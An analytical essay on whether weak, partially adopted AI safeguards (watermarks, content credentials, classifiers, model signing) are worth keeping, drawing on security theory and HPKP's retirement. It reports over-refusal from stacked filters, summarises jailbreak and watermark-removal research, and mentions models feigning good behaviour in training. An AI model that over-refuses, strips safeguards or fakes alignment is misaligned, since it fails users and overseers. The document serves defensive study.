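# When weak, partially adopted AI safeguards are worth keeping rather than retiring

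## What are these safeguards, and why is it disputed whether to keep them?

An AI safeguard is a technical measure for preventing, detecting or tracing harmful use of an AI system or its output. Developers build safeguards into chatbots and image generators, platforms check for some of them, and lawmakers have begun to require a few. A determined person can get around several of the best known with little effort, and only some developers and platforms use them. Security engineers have argued for decades over whether protections with these defects are worth keeping, and people who work on AI are now having the same argument over watermarks, content credentials, classifiers and model signing.

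One round of the dispute began in August 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, started watermarking the text its new models write. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect for new systems that month, requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form. Anthropic's mark is a statistical pattern in word choice that readers cannot see. Anthropic acknowledges in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that a complete rewrite removes the mark, though light editing probably does not.

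The Apple commentator John Gruber (2026) criticized this in *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’ Without Explaining How*, complaining that Anthropic would have to explain the mark before anyone could detect it, and that "anyone can simply remove it" after that. The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) had made a similar argument a month earlier in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*. Removal tools appeared within days, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI watermark already has removal tools*. The first version of the most popular tool took about five hours to build, although the tool does not guarantee that the mark is gone.

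Defenders of the watermark conceded that it is easy to remove, so the dispute is over what use it still has. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who proposed the underlying method at OpenAI in 2022, agreed that a little extra work defeats the watermark but welcomed it anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued that it has almost no downside and that making AI text harder to pass off as human is mostly enough.

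### The four safeguards

A watermark is a hidden, machine-readable signal that a developer adds to AI output as it is generated, using tiny changes to pixels in images or choices among words that would work about equally well in text. Anyone with the matching key can estimate how likely it is that the model helped produce the content, but a positive result can't establish more than that. Anthropic's detector, for example, cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. A negative result doesn't show where the text came from, since it could have been written by a person, by another company's model, or by Claude and then thoroughly edited.

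Content credentials are signed records of a file's origin and edits. They are stored in the file's metadata, in a format developed by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Google and Adobe. Camera makers, photo editors and AI developers can all write them, and anyone with the right software can check the signature and whether the file still matches its record. A valid credential cannot show that a picture is truthful, because a camera will also sign a photograph of a staged event. A screenshot drops the record, so the new image looks like a file that never had one.

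A classifier is a model that sorts inputs or outputs into classes, such as harmful and harmless or human-written and AI-written. Developers run classifiers over requests to catch people seeking help with weapons, for example. Teachers run them over essays, and Aaronson sends colleagues who suspect cheating to one called Pangram. Classifiers have a major advantage over marks and credentials because they need no cooperation from whoever made the content. They return a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a case is flagged. Lowering the cut-off raises the true-positive rate (the share of target cases correctly flagged), but it also raises the false-positive rate (the share of innocent cases wrongly flagged). A flag is therefore always an estimate, and it cannot establish what the person intended.

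Model signing protects the model's own files. The developer computes a short digital fingerprint of the files and signs it with a private key. Anyone who downloads the files can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the signed one. A match shows that the holder of that key published exactly these files, but the user still needs a reason to believe the key belongs to the named developer. A signature doesn't help users who never check it, and it can't show that the model is safe or had no hidden flaws when it was signed.

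### Weakness, coverage and what a layer adds

A weak safeguard is one that a motivated person can defeat with modest effort, or that often fails even when nobody attacks it. In RAND's *The Case for and Against AI Watermarking* (2024), information scientist Chad Heitzenrater pointed out that people with no bad intent damage image watermarks whenever they re-save, crop or edit a picture. He also explained that robustness (how much processing the mark survives), fidelity (how little it changes the content) and capacity (how many bits it carries) trade off against one another, so a tougher mark usually changes the content more or carries fewer bits.

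Partial adoption is a separate problem, in which only some of the developers, platforms or users a safeguard depends on have taken it up. City AM's *Even Claude says AI watermarking is no ‘silver bullet’* identified Elon Musk's xAI as the only major maker of language models that had not signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content, though the EU's AI Act still binds the company. Coverage, the share of relevant cases in which the safeguard applies and still works when someone checks, is a more useful measure than the number of signatories. If nine in ten AI-written essays carried a watermark on leaving the model and editing destroyed half of those marks, coverage would be 45%.

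False assurance is trust in a safeguard, or in whatever it leaves unflagged, beyond what its performance justifies. Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta, then both at the Stanford Internet Observatory, described two ways this could happen with watermarks in *Beyond Watermarks* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2024). Once people learn to read a watermark as the sign of a fake, a propagandist can pass off a fake as real by making it with a model that leaves no mark. The propagandist can also add a counterfeit mark to a picture of a real event so that people dismiss it. Klyman and DiResta offered this as a forecast and did not measure how readers behave.

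A safeguard's marginal protection is the harm that would get through if someone removed it and kept all the others. It can be close to zero even for a check that works. In *AI text watermarking is not a big deal*, Goedecke argues that the watermark will catch almost nobody new, because any reader suspicious enough to paste a passage into Anthropic's detector could already have pasted it into Pangram. Mowshowitz uses the same overlap to defend the watermark, since a cheat who strips it still has to get past Pangram. Anyone could rework a text until Pangram passes it, but Mowshowitz observes that hardly anyone bothers. Neither writer counts the people whom one check catches and the other misses, which would settle the point.

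### Defense in depth and security theater

Defense in depth began as a military idea. Commanders who doubt that any single line will hold place several positions one behind another, so that an attacker loses time and strength breaking through the first before reaching the next. Nuclear engineers adopted the principle for reactors, where fuel cladding, a steel pressure vessel and a containment building separate the radioactive material from the public. Around 2000, the US National Security Agency promoted it for computer networks, in guidance based on the assumption that every security product has weaknesses and that an adversary will eventually find them.

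Engineers who accept that assumption have no reason to demand that each part be perfect. A mail filter that lets some fraudulent messages through is still worth running if a second check at login stops most thieves who obtain a password that way. But people who use this reasoning tend to leave out its conditions. The layers have to fail for different reasons, because a second check adds no protection against a trick that defeats both. The NSA's guidance asked that each layer present its own obstacle, and that layers detect attacks as well as block them.

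The opposing idea is security theater, a term that security technologist Bruce Schneier popularized in his 2003 book *Beyond Fear* for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. One of his stock examples is the guard who checks photo ID in an office lobby, even though an attacker can carry ID like anyone else. Such measures use up money and attention, and they do further damage when people who feel protected become less careful.

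Schneier later defended some security theater. His 2007 essay "In Praise of Security Theater" describes the electronic bracelets that hospitals put on newborns to prevent abduction. Strangers very rarely steal babies from hospitals, so the bracelets prevent little, but they calm parents whose fear far exceeds the danger. He also defended the tamper-resistant packaging that drug makers introduced after the Tylenol poisonings of 1982. A poisoner with a syringe could get past the seal, but it brought the public's alarm closer to the real risk, which was tiny. On this view, theater is useful when people are more afraid than they should be, and harmful when it leaves them not afraid enough. An AI safeguard can do both at once, since the same label might calm a reader who distrusts every photograph and mislead one who trusts any picture without a label.

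### How the argument has run in AI

Much of the writing on AI watermarks dates from early 2024. In October 2023 a White House executive order called for federal guidance on watermarking, and a US defense bill then set up a competition for tools. At the time, no major developer had put a text watermark into wide use. Several works from that period now hold up only in part.

The sharpest criticism came from security engineers. In *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, published on the national-security site Lawfare, Gleichauf and Geer (2024) judged watermarking by their own field's rules. Security design starts with a threat model, an account of who the adversary is and which failures the defender can tolerate, and they found none for language models. They also applied the rule of "no silent failure", which holds that a defender should be able to tell when someone has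 breached a defense. A visible signature breaks that rule because a document that has lost its signature looks exactly like one that never had one. Hiding the mark is supposed to prevent removal, but an attacker with access to the detector can keep altering a text until the detector gives the desired result. And no rule can bind developers who do not want to take part. Gleichauf and Geer advised against choices that would be hard to reverse, but allowed that a probability of machine authorship might be good enough in education, where the stakes are lower.

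One of their premises no longer fits. They assumed that the algorithm was the secret, so a single leak would discredit every mark its owner had ever issued. Google DeepMind has published the scheme that Anthropic adapted, and only the key is secret. A leaked key would still cast doubt on the texts it had marked, but the developer could switch to a new key without redesigning the system. Their point about silent failure still holds, since Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrase and short passages among the reasons text from Claude may show no mark.

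Klyman and DiResta shared most of these doubts but leaned toward defense in depth. They called watermarking worth pursuing because it adds friction for the average user, which should reduce the volume of manipulative content, though it barely deters a sophisticated adversary. Their "tiered defense" combines watermarks with better detection, hidden fingerprints that identify a model even after others modify it, and laws against specific harms such as nonconsensual sexual images. Heitzenrater was more concerned with how people interpret the results. He treated a mark as grounds for suspicion and its absence as no evidence about malicious intent, and he counted the effort of winning users' trust among the drawbacks of any scheme.

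*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, a 2025 position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a different criticism. It argues that a developer can satisfy a rule with a mark that nobody audits, which it calls "symbolic compliance", and that commercial incentives discourage anything stronger. Aaronson's account of OpenAI supports the point about incentives. He writes that its leadership declined to deploy his watermark mostly for fear that customers would leave for a competitor without one. The EU's code, which had around 190 signatories by August 2026, weakens that motive by binding many competitors at once. A voluntary code is less suited to providing the independent audits and enforcement that the paper also demands.

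In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026), the internet law scholar Lilian Edwards discusses the Claude case. She expects ordinary people to go along with automatic marks and the unscrupulous to evade them, as happened with mandatory labels on spam. She still thinks the marks will survive in everyday use, because most people do not bother with removal tools. She fears that platforms might later start to treat a mark, or the lack of one, as presumptive evidence of deception. According to a UK parliamentary briefing she cites from earlier in 2026, no major platform had yet filtered content that way.

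### Five options

The dispute often sounds like a choice between keeping a safeguard and scrapping it, but its owner has more room than that.

| Option | What happens to the safeguard | What changes for users |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | It runs as before | Nothing |
| Repair | Engineers fix the mechanism, or more developers and platforms adopt it | The check works more often |
| Demote | It keeps running | The product stops presenting it as a sign of safety |
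| Replace | Another measure takes over its job | Users learn to rely on a different check |
| Retire | It stops running | Users lose the check and any comfort they took from it |

OpenAI retired its own classifier for AI-written text in July 2023. Few critics of watermarks want to retire them. The 2025 position paper calls for repairing them. Guillaume Meyer, who wrote the popular removal tool, says he favors attribution but objects to watermarking, and he would rather use C2PA. Edwards also prefers C2PA but notes that text loses its metadata when someone pastes it into an email. Gruber (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, comes closest to wanting the watermark retired, mainly because he thinks it corrupts the prose. Aaronson rejects that reason because the model picks among likely words at random with or without a watermark.

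EU law also requires companies that offer generative AI there to mark its output, so Anthropic cannot simply retire its text watermark in the EU. It can still decide how strongly to encourage people to rely on a detection result, and its help page already describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive".

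## How much protection does a layer add if it often fails and many do not use it?

Whether to keep, repair or retire a safeguard depends first on how much protection it adds to the other layers. Defenders of weak safeguards seldom quantify this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The added protection is easy to calculate if the layers fail independently, which most people assume without saying so, but it is much smaller if they don't.

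### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose 1,000 attempts to get harmful help from a chatbot must each pass three filters, which stop 90%, 70% and 50% of attempts. Suppose also that the filters fail independently, meaning that an attempt that gets past one is no more likely than any other to get past the rest. The first filter lets 100 attempts through, the second stops 70 of those, and the third stops 15 of the remaining 30. The 15 attempts that succeed are 1.5% of the total, which is the product of the three miss rates (0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.015).

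How much protection a filter adds depends on which other filters are running. Switching off the weakest filter lets 30 of the 1,000 attempts through instead of 15. Removing it therefore doubles the number of successful attacks, although it stops only 1.5% of attempts. On a service that receives a million such attempts, that is 15,000. The same filter would stop 500 of the 1,000 attempts if it were the only one, and 50 if it ran with only the 90% filter.

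If the 90% filter catches everything that the other two catch, 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed whether the developer keeps the 70% and 50% filters or removes one or both. Each of the weaker filters would look useful if tested alone, but adds no protection beyond the 90% filter.

| Filters running | Gets through if failures are independent | Gets through if the 90% filter catches all that the others catch |
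|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.5% | 10% |
| Without the 50% filter | 3% | 10% |
| Without the 70% filter | 5% | 10% |
| Without the 90% filter | 15% | 10% to 30% |

The bottom right entry is a range because it depends on how far the 70% and 50% filters overlap with each other.

Most real cases fall between the two columns. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two filters that check the same inputs. If the filters miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the attempts, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

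p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the share that would get through if the filters failed independently, and the second is the penalty for overlap. For the 90% and 50% filters, the total is 5% plus 15% times ρ. A correlation of 0.2 raises it to 8%. A moderate-sounding correlation of one third raises it to 10%, which is what the 90% filter lets through by itself, so the 50% filter adds no protection.

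### Why AI safeguards miss the same things

Engineers learned long ago not to assume that failures are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a well-known test by the computer scientists Knight and Leveson, who studied programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

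AI safeguards often have even more in common. Many classifiers are themselves language models, or small additions to one. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) warns that such a guardrail may share training data, design choices and evaluation methods with the system it checks, even when the two come from different sources. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although rival companies built them. It suggests overlapping internet text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes.

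Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Such agreement was more common between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies. Upgrading two classifiers to better underlying models may therefore make each one stronger but also increase the chance that both make the same mistakes.

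Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of such overlap. Nine models from seven families judged questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were right 91% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. The panel never did meaningfully better than its best single member. Two filters that each miss 10% of attempts would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but about 4.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.39.

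None of this work tested safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025) came closer in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, where they asked which conditions would defeat several alignment techniques at once. These techniques are ways of training or building AI systems so that they don't cause harm. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and in 10% of cases if their failures coincided perfectly. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven failure modes, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to be well-behaved during training.

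Two of the techniques, training a model on ratings from another AI and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one, were open to the same six failure modes. Training on human ratings, the standard method, was open to five of those six. A more promising combination paired debate, in which two AIs argue before a human judge, with representation engineering, which directly alters a model's internal activity. The only failure mode they shared was that a model might apply what it learned in training to new situations in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by reasoning and call the analysis exploratory, so the table is better evidence that the question matters than that each entry is right.

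They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails in the same cases as the others. This is the best argument for keeping some weak safeguards. Adding an 85% filter to a 90% filter does nothing if it catches only what the 90% filter already catches, while adding an independent filter that stops 30% cuts the share getting through from 10% to 7%.

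### What happened when researchers stacked seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much safeguards overlap by putting seven of them around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and running automated attacks that adapted to each one. With no protection, the main attack drew harmful answers to 74% of 100 test requests. A guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests and answers, cut this to 3%. One other safeguard cut it to 65%, and the remaining five had no statistically significant effect. All seven together cut it to 2%, which was not significantly different from the result with the guard model alone.

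They also tested the stack without the guard model. They tried four pairs of the weaker safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone. All six together let through 57% of requests, against 65% for the best of the six, so the other five lowered the rate by 7 points. A developer who tested each safeguard separately and counted only the requests that got past all six would have predicted 47%.

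The extra layers also increased refusals of harmless requests. Out of 100 such requests, the unprotected model refused 8, the guard model refused 26, and the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused on its own. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398.

A different attack, with about a thirtieth as many tries, got past the guard model 19% of the time, so keeping the guard model and dropping everything else could be a mistake. A layer's strength against one kind of attacker is a poor guide to its strength against another, and a developer who has tested only one attack doesn't know which layer to cut.

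The overlap arose mainly because it is easier to get the model to answer some harmful requests than others, rather than because the safeguards were alike. This difference between requests explained 71% of the association among the six weaker safeguards. Layers can therefore fail together even when they work in quite different ways, because they all protect the same model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the work on Llama 2, a model that refuses far more readily. One safeguard blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but barely changed the outcome, because nearly everything it blocked would have failed anyway. A filter's logs can therefore overstate the protection it adds. Both models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones, so the percentages won't carry over, but the reason for testing the whole stack with and without the layer in question still applies.

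### Casual misuse, adaptive attackers and raised cost

A single block rate also doesn't distinguish between casual users and adaptive attackers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 attempts come from casual users who give up when blocked, and 100 come from adaptive attackers who know about the safeguard and work around it. A weak filter that stops 80% of the casual attempts and none of the adaptive ones blocks 720 attempts, or 72% of the total. If each adaptive attempt does fifty times as much harm as a casual one, the filter prevents only about 12% of the harm.

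Other harms come mostly from the number of people involved, as when students hand in a chatbot's essay unedited or people post fake pictures for fun. A filter that stops only the lazy ones can prevent most of this harm. Zvi Mowshowitz's defense of text watermarks relies on this point. The objection that "anyone can remove it" defeats his argument only if people actually remove the watermark.

Against a persistent attacker, a layer mostly increases the number of tries needed to get through. In the example above with independent filters, each attempt has a 1.5% chance of getting past three filters and a 3% chance of getting past two. An attacker who can keep trying fresh variations therefore has a 50% chance of success after about 46 attempts with the weakest filter in place, and after about 23 without it. The extra tries matter if each one costs money or risks a ban, but if they are free and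 anonymous, the filter delays the attacker by only a few minutes.

Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system they had tested, but the effort required differed greatly. In two tests on biological misuse, six months apart, experts jailbroke the earlier system within 10 minutes of work and the later one after more than seven hours.

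Experts got past the safeguards on both systems, but the later system took them about forty times as long, and AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did. The earlier system fell so fast because its flaw was already public. Any safeguard that works by making misuse take more effort has this weakness, because once someone publishes a method, everyone else can use it with little effort. For example, the most popular remover of Anthropic's text watermark took five hours of work, which nobody else has to repeat. The protection lasts only as long as the defender keeps fixing the flaws that attackers publish.

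Some attackers stop when attacking becomes harder. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) models a contest in which each side weighs the cost of a unit of effort against what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to gain is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep it that way. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the defender has to do everything possible and the attacker keeps trying anyway. An extra layer that raises the attacker's costs can move the contest from the second case to the first. This is most likely against people with little to gain, and rarely happens against a well-funded group that wants one particular result.

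### When only some developers take part

The calculations so far assume that every attempt meets the filters, but under partial adoption many never do. Varian described three ways a group's efforts can combine, and illustrated them with city walls. In the total-effort case, the strength of a single wall depends on the combined work of all its builders. In the weakest-link case, the wall varies in height and attackers come over at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

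One AI safeguard can belong to different cases for different users. Casual users mostly take whatever tool is at hand, so for them marking AI images is a total-effort case. If developers with 70% of the market mark their output, roughly 70% of casual images are marked when they are generated, and each new participant raises that share. For people who want an unmarked image, marking is a weakest-link case, because they look for a developer who doesn't mark and need only one. Model signing is partly a best-shot case, because one user who checks a signature, finds a mismatch and raises the alarm protects people who never check.

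The cases also differ in who will make an effort voluntarily. In Varian's total-effort model, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. In the weakest-link model, the party with the least to gain sets the level for everybody, since nobody benefits from doing more than the party that does the least. Adding more parties makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less reliable. A safeguard that fails unless everyone adopts it therefore becomes less reliable as the number of people who can publish an AI model keeps growing.

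Varian recommends a negligence rule for weakest-link problems, under which a court sets a standard of care and anyone who falls short pays for the failure. A legal duty to mark AI output, like the EU's, similarly sets a common minimum standard, but it can do little about models that people have already downloaded and can alter.

People determined to get around safeguards usually turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI notes that users can easily strip out these models' trained refusals and switch off any separate monitors, and that the developer can't patch a copy on somebody else's computer. On cyber tasks, AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. When a task needs the very best model, safeguards on closed models delay attackers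 by the length of the current gap. AISI argues that this delay, sometimes called an adaptation buffer, is worth having because defenders can use it to prepare. Safeguards add hardly any delay for tasks that last year's models already do well, such as writing a student essay.

Companies' own numbers also overstate a filter's protection when people switch to other tools. If a filter stops 80% of attempts on one service but a quarter of the people it turns away succeed with another tool, it has stopped only 60% of attempts overall, while the company's logs will still show 80%.

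### How early adopters can benefit before others join

Weak adoption can be temporary or permanent, and it helps to know which. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models users who each compare the cost of adopting a technology with a benefit that grows as others adopt it. Until the share of adopters reaches a tipping point, the cost exceeds the benefit for everyone, so nobody adopts, even though all of them might be better off if they adopted together.

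Tools that prove where a message came from are also harder to rely on when only some honest senders use them, because an unsigned message could be a forgery or come from an honest person who doesn't sign. If every honest sender signed, recipients could treat any unsigned message as a forgery. Until then, they must either accept unsigned messages and lose the benefit of signing, or reject them and cut themselves off from everyone who hasn't adopted it. Viewers face the same problem with an image that has no mark or credential.

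Ozment and Schechter list several ways to get past low adoption. Governments or powerful customers can require everyone to adopt the technology, or enough people to reach the tipping point. Developers can bundle it with something people already want, groups can agree to adopt it together, and someone can subsidize the cost. The most useful option for a weak safeguard is to find a setting where a single organization benefits from adopting it alone. SSH, which lets people log in securely to distant computers, spread this way. Most of its users were connecting to their own organization's machines, so a system administrator could switch the whole organization over and get nearly the full benefit at once, regardless of what the rest of the internet did.

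A safeguard that benefits a single organization doesn't always spread more widely, though. IPsec, a standard meant to protect all internet traffic, was mostly used in companies' private networks. Requiring only some users to adopt a safeguard can also fail to make it widespread. Credit card companies made online merchants adopt HTTPS, the secure version of the web's basic protocol, but fewer than 300,000 HTTPS certificates existed in 2006, when .com alone had 40 million registered names.

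Early adopters can also protect themselves against unsigned forgeries if they have a trustworthy way to announce that they always sign. Ozment and Schechter wanted internet domains to publish that promise in a signed directory. A recipient could then reject an unsigned message sent under a listed domain's name and still accept unsigned messages from everyone else. The same approach would work for a news agency that promised to attach content credentials to every photograph it published. A picture under the agency's name without credentials would then be suspicious, even if no other agency had joined. The agency would have to keep its promise without exception, and viewers or their software would have to know about it.

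Internet engineers disagree about how far partial protection can go. The IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, endorses "opportunistic security", in which two computers encrypt their traffic whenever both can and otherwise communicate without encryption, so deployment can proceed gradually. But Trammell (2018) observed in *Optional Security Is Not An Option* that optional security protocols have proved hard to deploy, partly because of uncertain incentives and partly because of the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how rare attacks are. If almost every failed check has an innocent cause, people learn to ignore them.

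How much partial adoption weakens a safeguard depends on what the safeguard does. Encrypting a conversation makes it safer from eavesdroppers whether or not other people encrypt theirs. Marks and signatures are meant to help people distinguish good content from bad, so their value depends on what people can infer when one is missing. Watermarks and content credentials are much closer to this second kind.

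### What a flag means, and what its absence means

Bayes' rule, which determines how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate, shows how to interpret a missing mark. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 images are synthetic, that 60% of the synthetic images carry a mark when they leave the generator, that 80% of those marks survive editing and re-saving, and that a detector reads 95% of the survivors. These rates are illustrative, and measured rates vary a good deal. Then 300 images start with a mark, 240 still have it when somebody checks, and the detector flags 228, or 45.6% of the synthetic images.

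The check does not flag the other 772 images. These include all 500 genuine images and the 272 synthetic ones it missed, so the probability that an unflagged image is synthetic is 272 in 772, or about 35%, down from 50% before the check. That is an improvement, but the probability is still too high for a viewer to trust the image.

A flag is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine images, it flags 5 of them along with the 228 synthetic ones, so a flagged image has a 98% chance of being synthetic. In general, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is synthetic by the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which here is about 46. The absence of a flag only reduces the odds to 0.55 times what they were, so most of a weak mark's value comes from positive results.

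The reliability of a positive result also depends on how common synthetic images are in the pool. If only 1 image in 100 is synthetic, a pool of 10,000 holds 100 synthetic images, and the detector flags about 46 of them. It also flags 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so about two flags in three are false alarms, even though the detector's error rates are the same. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would bring the share of correct flags back up to about 82%. Anyone who checks large amounts of mostly genuine material needs a very low false-positive rate, and may reasonably accept a lower detection rate to get it.

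In this example, universal adoption would help more than making every mark survive. If every developer marked its images and nothing else changed, the chance that an unflagged image is synthetic would fall from 35% to about 19%. If every mark survived but adoption stayed at 60%, it would fall only to about 30%. The lack of a mark would be real reassurance only if both changes were made, which would bring the chance under 5%.

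These figures assume that people who want to deceive use the same tools as everyone else, but they probably don't. Suppose 50 of the 500 synthetic images are meant to deceive, and their makers all avoid marks. The detector can still flag 228 images, but all of them are harmless. The 50 deceptive images are among the 772 without a flag, where they make up 6.5% of the images, compared with 5% of the whole pool. An unflagged image is therefore slightly more likely to be deceptive than an image nobody has checked.

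### Why nobody can prove a layer unnecessary

Removing a layer of uncertain value and waiting to see whether harm follows rarely settles an argument about whether the layer is needed. Herley (2016) explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. A break-in proves that a system was insecure, but no length of time without one proves that it is secure, because the break-in may simply not have happened yet. No evidence can therefore refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, since a critic would have to show that a system without the measure is secure.

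As a result, a newly discovered or merely imagined attack can justify adding a measure, but no observation can justify removing one, so errors and wasted effort accumulate. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. For 100 accounts with passwords of 40 random bits each, this means remembering 4,525 random bits, which is about as hard as memorizing the first 1,362 decimal places of π. Each rule is enough to stop some attack, and people wrongly come to treat all of them as necessary.

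The more modest claim that a measure improves security can be almost as hard to refute. Lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless a ship sinks, so a backup measure may be valuable and still have no visible effect for years. Attackers may leave a hole alone because they have an easier way in. And an attack that hits one user in a million each year is too rare to show up in any study of ordinary size. Critics of a safeguard face the same problem, since the absence of harm after a developer drops a watermark doesn't prove that the watermark was useless.

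Herley proposes naming in advance the conditions under which a measure should make a visible difference. If those conditions hold and outcomes don't change, the claim made for the measure is false. "Defense in depth requires this filter" can't be tested this way, but "With the other filters running, this one lowers the success rate of these attacks" can. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested claims of the second kind when they attacked their stack with and without the guard model.

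A test like that can set an upper limit on a layer's marginal protection, but it can't prove that the protection is zero. If a layer catches nothing that the others missed in 300 independent test attempts, its true contribution against that kind of attempt is probably below 1%. The same kind of test could help settle the disagreement between Sean Goedecke and Mowshowitz over text watermarks, if somebody ran both Anthropic's detector and Pangram on AI-written essays like those students actually hand in. The result would apply only to those essays and to this year's editing habits, and a new removal tool would be a reason to repeat the test.

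## Which weak protections did software security retire, and why?

Nobody can prove that a protection is unnecessary, as Herley argued, but engineers have retired some anyway. Four cases are well documented, because the people involved debated them on public mailing lists or published their reasons. Chrome's XSS Auditor ran for nearly every user of the browser but was easy to bypass. Browser key pinning, PGP signatures on Python packages and Docker Content Trust could stop real attacks, but hardly anyone used them.

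### Browser key pinning (HPKP)

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to its domain. Organizations called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and every browser trusts a long list of them. Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any site, so an attacker who tricks or breaks into one authority can impersonate a bank that has never dealt with that authority.

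HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP), a 2015 standard, let a site reduce that risk. The site sent each visitor's browser a list of the keys it intended to use, and the browser stored the list for a period the site chose. On later visits the browser refused to connect unless one of those keys appeared in the site's certificate or in those of the authorities vouching for it.

Few sites ever sent such a list. The Chrome engineer Chris Palmer (2017) proposed dropping the feature in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*. The best count available at the time, a scan from August 2016, found pinning on 375 of the million most popular sites and a mode that only reported violations on another 76.

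Palmer wanted pinning removed mainly because it could do more damage than the attacks it prevented. A site that lost its keys, or whose certificate authority reorganized its own certificates, would lock out returning visitors until their browsers' stored lists of pinned keys expired. Site owners could not fully guard against this, because authorities and browser makers decide which certificate chains a browser will accept.

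Pinning also endangered sites that had never used it. An attacker who obtained a fraudulent certificate for such a site, even briefly, could send visitors a list containing the attacker's keys. Their browsers would then reject the real site, and the attacker could demand a ransom for the matching key. Palmer called this hostile pinning and acknowledged that there were no confirmed or even rumored cases.

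In reply to the proposal, a participant called jbash argued that it was unreasonable to judge such a measure after a couple of years, because it might need 10 or 15 to catch on. The internet would be in serious trouble, jbash wrote, if engineers had given up on IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, after two years of slow adoption. Another participant, who worked on the encrypted messaging service Cyph, asked why pinning needed mass adoption, since it suited a small set of sites with an unusual need for confidentiality.

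Palmer had already told a different critic in the thread that "the market has spoken" and that people don't want to make their own sites unreachable. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but a feature can still be valuable to a few hundred sites. The risk of hostile pinning is what answers Cyph's point, because every site was exposed as long as browsers obeyed the header, including all those that got no benefit. More time wouldn't have helped with lockouts either, since wider adoption would have brought in less expert administrators.

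Chrome removed HPKP in version 72. Medley's *Deprecations and removals in Chrome 72* gives low adoption and the risks of lockout and hostile pinning as the reasons. Firefox kept it a little longer. In the Mozilla discussion *consider removal of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)*, one commenter suggested repairs, such as having the browser store a site's keys only if the visitor came back a day or so later, which would defeat an attacker who controlled the site only briefly. No browser maker adopted this idea.

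In 2019, some Firefox users could no longer open databreaches.net, a news site about data breaches, because of the site's own key pins. A Mozilla developer said such failures lead people to call Firefox broken and recommend another browser. Once Chrome had dropped pinning, users blamed Firefox for site owners' pinning mistakes, and Mozilla removed the feature in Firefox 72.

#### What became of the replacement

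Palmer recommended that site owners switch to Expect-CT, a header that let a site ask browsers to report or refuse certificates that didn't comply with Certificate Transparency. Under that system, certificate authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs, so site owners can look for any they didn't request.

Several people in the thread objected that logging was a different kind of protection. Pinning blocked a fraudulent certificate at once, whereas logging only makes it visible. Somebody must then notice it, contact the certificate authority and wait for browsers to stop accepting it. Large companies have staff and outside researchers watching the logs, but jbash pointed out that nobody would watch them for a small local site.

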